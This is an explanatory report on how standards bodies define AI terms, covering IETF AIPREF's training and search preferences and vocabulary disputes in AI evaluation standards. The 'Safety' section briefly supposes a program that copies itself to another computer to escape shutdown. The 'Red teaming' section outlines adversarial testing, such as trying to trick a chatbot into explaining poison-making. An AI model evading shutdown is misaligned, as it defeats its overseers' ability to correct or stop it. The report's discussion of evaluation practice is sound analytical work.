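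Fine-tuning was among the remaining problems. Participants at a March meeting discussed whether the December draft's sentence on how fine-tuning specialises a general-purpose model belonged there. According to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), Thomson saw this as a question about the scope of "AI training". Another participant hoped people at AI companies could help with a definition. Needham wanted the category to cover every aspect of what the draft called foundation model production.

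The group met again on 14 and 15 April. Subject to confirmation on the mailing list, it decided to delete the definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01*, 2026). The December text had defined AI as an engineered system "of sufficient complexity" that learns from data, which left unclear how much complexity was sufficient. The group also dropped the word "large". Two weeks later, Keller and Thomson (2026) published a draft whose training category covered "the production or refinement of an AI model that can generate content".

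These deletions removed two vague boundaries, so nobody had to agree on how many parameters make a model large, a number that would have dated quickly, or whether a spreadsheet formula counts as AI. "Refinement" covered fine-tuning without naming it. The new draft also used "unknown" throughout, as Needham had asked, and dropped a list of situations in which someone might justifiably ignore a preference, such as making captions for people with disabilities. For search, a test of an application's "primary purpose" replaced the requirement for verbatim excerpts, so a search engine could now translate an excerpt.

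The editors also added a warning, in capitals, that the contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The December draft had carried no such note.

### The text of September 2026

Another draft, by Keller and Thomson, went into a meeting at the end of August. The Keller and Thomson draft that followed in September has three categories:

- AI Training is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model".
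- AI Use is using an asset as input to such a model, unless the user provides the asset directly.
- Search is using an asset in an application whose main purpose is to select assets and direct users to them. The application must link to each asset it presents, and any excerpts must help users judge relevance. Summaries do not count as search.

The training definition is close to operational, because someone either changed a model's parameters or did not. It covers fine-tuning but not grounding, though it mentions neither. An engineer at the company could apply it, but an outside publisher could not check the answer.

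The September text also changes which models count. Under the April wording, a model counted if it "can generate content", which a modern language model can do even if its owner uses it only to detect spam. The September draft leaves out training for models that perform exclusively non-generative tasks, such as ranking or classification, even if they are capable of more. The test now depends on how the owner uses the model, which can change. If a company trains a ranking model on pages that had refused AI training and releases it as a chatbot a year later, the model fits the definition of a generative AI model only after the training is over.

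One section of the draft would partly address this by having companies pass on the preferences attached to training data when they distribute a model. The group has not decided whether to keep that section (issue 245), or whether giving a chatbot a web address counts as providing the page "directly" (issue 249). If it does, a site could not use the AI Use preference to stop a chatbot from reading an article that a user asks it to summarise.

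According to Cooper, by early November the group was close to settling the definition of "AI training" apart from some wording, and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of "search" after a more heated discussion. AI use, inference and grounding were still contentious. The August 2026 deadline had passed.

### One page, four drafts

Suppose a local newspaper wants readers to find an article through search engines but does not want AI companies to train on it. It allows search, disallows the training category, and states no other preference. The table shows what these preferences would mean under four of the drafts.

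| Use of the article | Sept 2025 | Dec 2025 | April 2026 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine indexes it and shows the headline, an excerpt and a link | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI answer above the search results summarises it, with a link | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but `ai-use=n` would refuse it |
| A company fine-tunes a large chatbot on it | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
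| A start-up trains a small text generator from scratch on a few thousand articles | Disallowed | Probably unknown | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| A search engine fine-tunes a large language model on it, only to rank results | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

All the drafts agreed on the plain search index and the fine-tuned chatbot. The December draft did not cover the small text generator because it was probably not a "foundation model". In the last row, the newspaper's two preferences applied to the same act. The December and April drafts allowed a search application to train AI models for its own purposes, but they did not specify which preference took precedence when the other prohibited training. In the September 2026 draft, the Search category explicitly overrides the other two.

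The AI answer is the hardest case, and it matters most to publishers. In September 2025 the newspaper could have refused it only by disallowing all automated processing except search, which might also have discouraged a university from counting how often newspapers mention floods. The next two drafts had no category the newspaper could use. Under the September 2026 draft, it can use `ai-use=n`, which Needham asked for in the last call, but the group is furthest from agreement on that category.

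A more recent practice is hard to classify. An AI company could have one model rewrite the article and then train a second model on the rewritten text. The rewriting is AI Use. Whether the company has also used the article "to modify the learned parameters" of the second model is open to interpretation, and the September draft does not cover data derived from an asset.

### The lines in the products

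Publishers want to refuse AI answers without giving up ordinary search results. Google prefers to offer its own controls, and its *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* called the subject complex because controls can affect how people find information and how websites get found. Model makers have been most willing to offer a choice about training. Each position reflects a commercial interest, but the parties also disagree about what "search" means, because a search engine can now show links and its own written answers on the same page.

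While the group was drafting, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) intervened. The trade publication PPC Land reported that Google confirmed in March 2026 that it was developing opt-out controls, and that by June the CMA had imposed a binding requirement. Google launched a test version of a setting that lets site owners take their pages out of AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational version of search. According to Google, owners can apply the setting to a whole site or make a different choice for part of it. PPC Land noted that the setting does not affect a site's ranking among the ordinary links or the use of its pages for training.

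For training, Google already had a robots.txt name called Google-Extended. It also covers grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. Google's controls therefore divide the uses differently from the IETF's draft:

| What Google does with a page | Category in the September 2026 draft | Google's control |
|---|---|---|
| Trains future Gemini models on it | AI Training | Google-Extended |
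| Uses it to ground an answer in the Gemini app | AI Use | Google-Extended |
| Uses it for an AI Overview above the search results | AI Use | The setting for AI features in search |

Under the IETF's definitions, the second and third rows are the same use, but Google groups the second with training and treats the third as part of its search engine. A regulator took a few months to obtain an opt-out that AIPREF had been unable to define in more than a year, although the regulator's opt-out applies to only one company.

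### The announcement of 30 October 2026

On 30 October, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic told AIPREF's mailing list that he had submitted a new draft, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day that they would support it. Kelley's idea is to use the line of robots.txt that normally names a crawler to name a purpose instead. The newspaper could write:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
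Allow: /press-releases/
```

This expresses a preference against AI training on everything except the press releases. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new commands or grammar to robots.txt. A crawler that does not recognize the name should treat the group as instructions for another robot. By contrast, the working group's attachment draft puts the preference on its own line, such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` (an example reproduced in *Initiative profile*), and software must be updated to read that line.

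Kelley took the meaning of "AI training" from the working group's vocabulary and left out search and AI use. The companies' plans differ, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reported:

| Company | When it will read the signal | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Sites that opted out through its older NoArchive and NoCache tags lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch |
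| Google | Aims for early 2027 | The signal will also keep a site out of grounded answers in Gemini |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Its existing crawler controls stay in force |
| Anthropic | No date | It has begun building support |

The signal is not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and according to Cooper, people submit more than 1,000 a year. According to the IETF's page for Kelley's draft, it has "no formal standing" in the standards process. AIPREF has adopted its own two drafts but had not yet considered Kelley's when the companies announced their support.

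### The case for and against the signal

A single rule now replaces a list that site owners had to extend every time a new company launched a crawler. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* makes this its main argument and encourages other providers to join. Cooper agreed that the approach's main value was simplicity, and noted that many existing crawlers could read the rule sooner than the working group's version. The companies that must act on the rule have promised to do so, whereas Do Not Track failed because the companies it depended on had no reason to act.

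Cooper mainly criticized the signal for not covering search. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market, and together they could have made it simple for a site to allow search but refuse AI training. Publishers had also become more concerned about inference, which the signal doesn't cover either.

Disagreement in the working group does not fully explain why the companies borrowed the definition of training but not the definition of search. The search definition was mostly agreed, and the training definition was not final either. The defence that the companies used the definition closest to agreement and left the others to the group is stronger for AI use, which had no accepted text to borrow. Omitting ranking does little practical harm, because the September definition of AI Training already excludes models that only rank.

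The companies have agreed on the signal's string but not yet on everything it means, much as SPF and Sender ID once interpreted the same email records differently. OpenAI applies the signal to "foundational generative AI training", which resembles the foundation-model wording the group dropped from its text in April. Google extends it to grounding, which the vocabulary draft places under AI Use. A newspaper that refuses training but would welcome a link in a Gemini answer cannot express that preference with this signal.

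The signal also faces an objection from the opposite direction. In June, before the companies' announcement, Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, argued against writing publishers' business interests into Internet standards. Automated access also powers tools that people use to find, preserve and analyse information online. The EFF wanted a strict signal in the Do Not Track dispute, but its position is consistent, because that data belonged to individual readers and this data consists of pages that anyone can read. A narrow training signal answers part of the objection because it does not ask archives or researchers to stop collecting pages, but it still covers a university that trains a generative model.

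If enough sites add the line to their robots.txt files, it may become a de facto standard whatever the working group does, as Cooper pointed out. AIPREF could adopt Kelley's draft, merge it into the attachment draft or continue with its own design. But the definition of "AI training" will become harder to change as more sites publish the signal, because a new definition would alter what their owners had already asked for. It will also be harder to persuade the four companies to accept a search or AI-use category that requires more of them, now that they have an opt-out they chose themselves.

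An agreement among four competitors also raises questions of competition law, which technical committees are badly placed to answer. In 2005, the chair of the ultra-wideband group ruled such a question out of order. On 25 November 2026, Nottingham (2026) took up the subject on AIPREF's mailing list in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*.

The IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November (dates from NSRC's *Summary Workshop Information*), but it is unclear whether the meeting brought Kelley's draft or the AI Use category closer to a decision. Microsoft is due to start reading the signal on 1 February 2027. The September vocabulary draft expires on 18 March unless the editors replace it first.

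## AI safety and evaluation: terms that standards writers do not yet share

Several organisations are writing guidance on testing AI systems, and each is compiling its own glossary, whereas AIPREF's participants argue over one shared text. An evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do, so its result depends on what the tester means by words such as "agent" and "capability". The current documents define such words differently, and some do not define them at all. There is no public sign that any of the projects has stalled over a definition, but most are at an early stage, and ISO's committees work in private.

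### Who is writing what

The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), is based on a corrected version from December 2025. A first amendment adds terms for generative AI. Public comment on its draft closed on 12 November 2025, according to SIST's *Informacijska tehnologija* (2025). A second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, entered the committee's work programme in October 2025.

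The same committee is writing the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. Part 3, which ANSI's web store lists as a draft, covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its purpose). Part 7 covers red teaming, and Part 8 covers the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. The published part and the planned ones are Technical Specifications, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full International Standard is not yet possible.

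NIST, the US measurement agency, publishes voluntary guidelines without needing a ballot. Apart from the "zero drafts" it prepares for formal standards bodies, it has issued several documents on evaluation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on its draft AI 800-2 and asked which terms the field should "use in a standardized manner". NIST (2025) had already attached a separate glossary to another evaluation report, AI 700-2.

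The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, links government institutes that test AI. It completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on language models.

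By October 2026, the European Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission refers developers to its Code of Practice instead, but only a harmonised standard can give them a presumption of conformity. In the United States, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the text or the metrics.

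| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI vocabulary | Published 2022, corrected December 2025 |
| 22989, Amendment 1 | Generative AI terms | Draft; public comment closed November 2025 |
| 22989, Amendment 2 | Further changes to the vocabulary | Registered October 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second draft specification, 2026 |
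| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality of text-generating systems | Proposal |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | Draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation framework | Draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps its users | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |
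| Network best practice | Automated evaluations | Completed July 2026 |
| EU standards for general-purpose models | Duties under the AI Act | Not requested as of October 2026 |

The documents do not even use "evaluation" the same way. The Network uses the word for a single set of tasks and calls the whole exercise a "testing run", but notes that others call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". Evaluators can resolve this by reading the glossary, but the terms below are harder because the choice of meaning changes what gets tested.

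### "Artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence"

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Federal agencies now have to use the new term in their reports, websites and policy documents.

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) changed the label but kept the definition. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that SI covers whatever "artificial intelligence" already covers in US law, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition includes spam filters. AI companies, however, typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The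 order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That period ended in late November.

The new name already appears in evaluation guidance. On 24 November NIST issued *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which asks for comments on SP 2400-801. "Uplift" is how much better people perform with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. A reader who knows only the industry's meaning of superintelligence could think the title refers to machines that do not yet exist.

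Renaming helped in 2004, when MARID gave its new email records a label that was not already in use. But "Super Intelligence", the new name for "artificial intelligence", already meant something else, and agencies now mix the two terms. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

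### "Safety"

Product standards treat safety as a threshold. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A circular saw that can cut off a finger is still safe in this sense if its guard and instructions reduce the risk to a level society accepts.

AI laboratories also use the word for how a model behaves towards the people in charge of it. Anthropic (January 2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, tells its models that they should generally put safety first, meaning that they should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. A chatbot that accepts every correction from its developer but recommends a dangerous dose of medicine is safe by that definition but unsafe by Guide 51's. A program that copies itself to another computer to escape a shutdown, and then does nothing, has undermined oversight, but an assessor using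 Guide 51 would have to show a risk of harm to somebody before calling it unsafe.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, from the ISO committee's own testing series, treats safety as one aspect of the quality of a text-generating system. That is convenient for a tester who needs one report, but it could let strong scores on other aspects of quality compensate for an intolerable risk, which Guide 51 does not allow. Whether the finished text will permit this depends on how its drafters combine the scores.

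Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, add more meanings of "safety". Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, sorted 39 safety benchmarks into seven concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal benchmarks reward caution, while over-refusal benchmarks penalise a model for being too cautious, such as when it declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. In the paper's tests, models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal.

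Some organizations have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the Network used to be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network says it has refocused on the science behind evaluations, and its glossary has no entry for "safety". Its members can therefore agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what a safe model is, but a government that wants to know whether a model is safe enough to release still has to decide what "safe" means.

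### "Red teaming"

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. In AI, it sometimes means attacking a system and sometimes looking for any kind of flaw. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined it broadly as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the Swiss testing company SGS, describes Part 7 as covering structured adversarial testing. The Network describes "red-team testing" as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities and groups it with tests of safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful output.

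Three ways of testing a medical chatbot show the differences.

- Specialists spend a week trying to trick it into explaining how to make a poison. Every definition covers this.
- A program sends it 10,000 stored requests for harmful information and counts the refusals. The Network includes automated refusal testing under red teaming. NIST's ARIA programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, separates model testing, red teaming and field testing, and a fixed list of requests looks more like model testing.
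- Doctors ask it ordinary questions and look for wrong doses. This fits the 2023 order, because a wrong dose is a flaw, but nobody is attacking the system.

A company that reports having "red-teamed" its chatbot might have done any of several kinds of testing. The difference matters in law because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing and gives red teaming as an example, but does not specify how much or what kind is enough.

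ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is supposed to define the terminology of red teaming as well as the methods. The project joined the work programme on 15 April 2025, and the Serbian standards body still lists it at that first stage. Part 8 is meant to build on Part 7, so a dispute over what counts as red teaming could delay both.

### "AI agent"

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent broadly, as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The Network defines it more narrowly, as a system that works autonomously towards goals, uses tools such as web browsers, makes successive decisions in a loop, and decides for itself how to do the job. A US defence lexicon on ai.mil lists three meanings. An agent can be a program acting on behalf of a person or organisation, the model in a reinforcement learning process (training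 by trial, error and reward), or a program that relies on a language model for complex tasks requiring planning and external tools.

The table applies these definitions to four systems.

| System | ISO/IEC 22989 | US defence lexicon | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets cold | Arguably | Only if it acts "on behalf of" the householder | No |
| A chess program that learned by playing itself | Yes | Yes, in the reinforcement learning sense | No: it uses no tools |
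| A chatbot that searches the Web once before answering | Probably | Unclear: the task may need no planning | Unclear: it uses a tool but may not run in a loop |
| A coding program that edits files, runs tests and retries until they pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lexicon accurately lists every meaning, but readers must guess which one a document uses. The third row causes the most trouble in practice because many chatbots now determine how often they search, so the same product may answer one question in a single step and spend an hour on the next.

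Evaluators need to know whether a system counts as an agent. The Network leaves agent evaluations out of its guidance because they raise extra problems, including how to design the software around the model and how to isolate it from other computers. It refers evaluators to NIST's AI 800-2 and other documents for those problems. Reliability is another such problem. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 runs of 14 models to describe a gap between benchmark scores and results in use.

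### "Capability" and what a test elicits

A test records what a model did under certain conditions, but people often want to know what it could do under better ones, especially if the ability is dangerous. Testers therefore adjust the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts to improve the model's performance. The Network calls this "capability elicitation", while NIST's AI 800-2 calls it "performance optimisation". The Network's term suggests that the model already had the ability, while NIST's refers only to the score. NIST's term is easier to defend because nobody can observe an ability except through performance.

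The Network adds that elicitation doesn't always aim at the upper limit of what a model can do. An evaluator may instead want to know how the model performs for a typical customer. Two evaluators could therefore both report a model's "capability", with one meaning its best performance and the other its ordinary performance.

The counting method alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and the tester gives it five independent attempts at each.

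| Rule for scoring a problem | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the five attempts | 20% |
| Solved if at least one attempt succeeds | 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) |
| Solved if at least three attempts succeed | 6% |

All three scores describe the same model. The second is useful to a risk assessor worried about hackers, since a hacker can try five times and use whichever attempt works. The third would be more useful to a hospital that wants a dependable assistant. The Network asks evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they intend to measure and to report which rule they used.

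Elicitation can also exaggerate a model's ability. If a tester rewrites the prompt until the score on a set of questions stops rising, part of the gain may come from quirks of those questions. The Network therefore recommends trying ideas on two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the remaining data, and reporting results only from the 20 to 30 per cent that the tester has not looked at. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. If a tester holds back 50 of 200 questions and the model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, against 7 for the full set. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark does not need such a big tuning set.

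The AI Act regulates general-purpose models partly by their "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. The legal threshold therefore depends on what testers have managed to record rather than on the upper limit of what those models can do, and it rises whenever a new model is recorded with greater capabilities.

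### One "hallucination rate", three possible denominators

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. *Glossary of Terms*, from the industry group AI Alliance, includes the word, with a caution that not all the terms it defines are industry standards. To calculate a hallucination rate, evaluators must decide what to divide by. If a model may decline to answer, for example, they could divide its false answers by the number of questions it was asked or by the number it answered.

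| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 18 | 24 |
| Declined | 12 | 36 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 18% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 20% | 38% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 40% |

Model A hallucinates less than model B by the first two percentages but more by the third. All three are reasonable measures. The first is how often a reply to a random question will be false. The second is how often an answer is false once the model has given one, which matters to a user deciding whether to trust it. The third is how often a model answers anyway when it does not have the correct answer, which A does in 18 of 30 cases and B in 24 of 60.

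Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calls the third figure the "hallucination rate". In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. A model with that rate that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would get about 24 wrong and decline 16, so the rate is not the share of its answers that are false.

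The third figure can rise even when a model makes no more mistakes. If model A learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it now has 80 right, 18 wrong and 2 declined, and its rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent. The rate is therefore most useful alongside the share of correct answers. A procurement rule that capped the rate alone could reject the more knowledgeable and less misleading of two models.

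Accuracy figures are similarly ambiguous. NIST warned in AI 800-3 that common ways of reporting benchmark results may conflate different notions of performance. A score can describe how a model did on the benchmark's own questions, or it can estimate how the model would do on the larger pool of questions they represent, and the estimate is less certain. NIST illustrated its statistical method with 22 models on three widely used benchmarks.

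### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Agreed definitions would help only if tests measured what the definitions describe. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to, as when a high score on an intelligence test is evidence of intelligence. Researchers have checked AI benchmarks for construct validity by reading the papers and by comparing the scores.

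*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new language model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the final 445. For each paper, the reviewers recorded how it defined what it measured, what tasks and scoring it used, and what its writers claimed.

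Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. By that count, only about four papers in ten had a widely agreed definition. Contested targets, such as "harmlessness", were common among benchmarks for alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

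Of the papers, 53.4 per cent gave evidence that their benchmark measured its target, 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than one in ten relied on complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also pointed out that mathematics questions from an exam taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

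Some of these judgements are uncertain. A second person reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first reviewer. Their average agreement score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and evaluators may have improved since then.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and gave the same label to benchmarks described as measuring similar things, such as "reasoning" or "bias". If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in much the same order. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

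Capability benchmarks ranked the models similarly whether or not they shared a label. Rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as well as reasoning tests matched one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Safety benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often agreed only weakly with others of the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

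A test's format could matter more than its subject. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that asked for free answers.

BBQ, a popular test of social bias, shows how a benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only bias result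 when they release a commercial model.

The safety benchmarks could be sound even though they agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues suggest that safety concepts may have several parts and may depend on the task, the user and the norms of the setting. Two sound benchmarks could then disagree because their makers weighted the parts differently, and a committee that picked one as its operational definition of safety would be choosing those weights for everyone. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so newer models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

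### Tests that go out of date

The AI systems these definitions describe are also changing faster than the standards. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic fields, designed to stay hard after models had mastered earlier tests. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best score on the full set was 8 per cent. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

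Claude could use tools, while the models in the 2025 paper had answered without them, so part of the rise comes from a change in what testers allowed. The later score is still real, but it measures a different kind of "capability", and readers cannot tell the two apart from the benchmark's name alone. The benchmark's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, so a standard that cited the benchmark would now have to specify which version it meant.

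The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam took 22 months, well within ISO's 36-month limit for reaching the approval stage. The red-teaming specification entered the work programme three months after the benchmark appeared. If a committee had written "fails Humanity's Last Exam" into a definition in early 2025, the definition would have covered every leading model then, but probably none by the time the committee voted.

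## Are disputed words the cause of delay, or disputed interests?

AI evaluation is missing from the table below because none of its projects has publicly stalled over a definition. The other seven disputes lasted from a few months to more than a decade.

| Body | Disputed term | Kind of dispute | Who stood to gain | Time spent | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C | "Information resource" | Vague boundary, with two readings of the rule | Hardly anyone, in money | About 11 years, on and off | A guide that avoided the term |
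| W3C | "Tracking" | Value judgement and boundary | Advertising companies, or privacy groups and browser makers | 27 months on the definition, seven years in all | The group closed, and most sites ignored the signal |
| IETF | "Sender" | One word for several things | Microsoft, or the developers of SPF | Less than a year in committee, ten years to a standard | Two experiments, then SPF |
| IEEE | Average power | Measurement | Two alliances of chip makers | About three years | Withdrawal |
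| IEC and IEEE | "Megabyte" | One word for two things | Disk makers, who had nothing to change | Two years at the IEC, four at the IEEE to trial use | Both published, but usage changed little |
| ISO and the EU | "Risk" | One word for two things | Companies already using ISO's AI standards | 41 months from request to first standard | The law fixed the meaning |
| IETF | "AI training" and "search" | Vague boundaries | Publishers, search engines or model makers | Since early 2025 | Open |

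Companies had money at stake in most of these disputes, which suggests that the real problem was conflicting interests, not the words. A company may understand a word and still fight over it because its definition affects who makes money. If so, better drafting only moves the argument to another word. After the Do Not Track group defined "tracking", for example, its members began to ask what "context" meant.

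### Committees as a war of attrition

Economists describe this kind of delay as a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides and whoever quits first loses the prize. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, where firms negotiate before committing themselves, with a market, where one firm acts alone and hopes that others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixture of the two did better still. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic created such a mixture in October 2026, when they backed their own training signal while AIPREF was still negotiating.

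*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2012) explains why committees in particular get stuck. A consensus rule lets each participant hold up a decision. In other kinds of bargaining, one firm could pay another to give way, but standards bodies discourage such payments because they might break competition law, since consumers seldom take part in the negotiations, and might lead firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of a payoff. If the sides cannot compromise on substance either, they can only wait.

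In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two firms each propose a standard, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, its sponsor gets *W* × *q* and the loser gets *L* × *q*. Vested interest is defined as (*W* − *L*)/*L*. If *W* is 60 and *L* is 40, vested interest is 0.5, and a firm would accept its rival's proposal only if it knew that proposal was more than 1.5 times as good as its own. The firm with the better proposal holds out longer, so the delay helps select the better standard. The delay grows with vested interest and disappears if winners and losers gain equally. It is most wasteful when both proposals are good, because the committee then waits a long time for a small improvement.

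This partial defence of delay applies better to a choice between two radio designs than to one between two definitions. Neither 1,000,000 nor 1,048,576 is a higher-quality meaning of "mega", so waiting can reveal only which side is more patient. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledged that small firms are often keener than large ones to have any standard at all, so the process may favour large firms' proposals.

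### A simple version with numbers

Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes, derived the simplest case, in which both sides know what winning is worth. Suppose that winning is worth *v* more than losing, and that each month of delay costs each side *c*. The derivation takes four steps:

1. If side A holds out for another month, it pays *c*.
2. Side B gives way during that month with some probability *p*, so A's expected gain from holding out is *p* × *v*.
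3. If *p* × *v* were more than *c*, A would never quit, and if it were less, A would quit at once. A real contest therefore needs the two to be equal, which makes *p* = *c*/*v*. By the same reasoning, A gives way at the rate *c*/*v* too.
4. The dispute ends when either side gives way, which happens at the rate 2*c*/*v*. The expected delay is therefore *v*/(2*c*).

If winning is worth $12 million to each side and each month of delay costs each side $0.5 million, each side has about a 1 in 24 chance of giving way in any month, and the expected delay is 12 / (2 × 0.5) = 12 months. About one such dispute in seven would last more than two years.

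By the end, each side has spent $6 million on average, which is what a 50% chance of winning $12 million is worth, so the contest has used up the whole prize. A coin toss on the first day would have given both sides the same chance at no cost, which is why Farrell and Saloner found that an immediate random choice beats a committee when the two sides are evenly matched.

The expected delay depends on the ratio of the prize to the monthly cost of waiting, so it stays at 12 months if both double. A dispute over $120,000 in which waiting costs each side $1,000 a month would last 60 months on average, five times as long as the dispute over $12 million.

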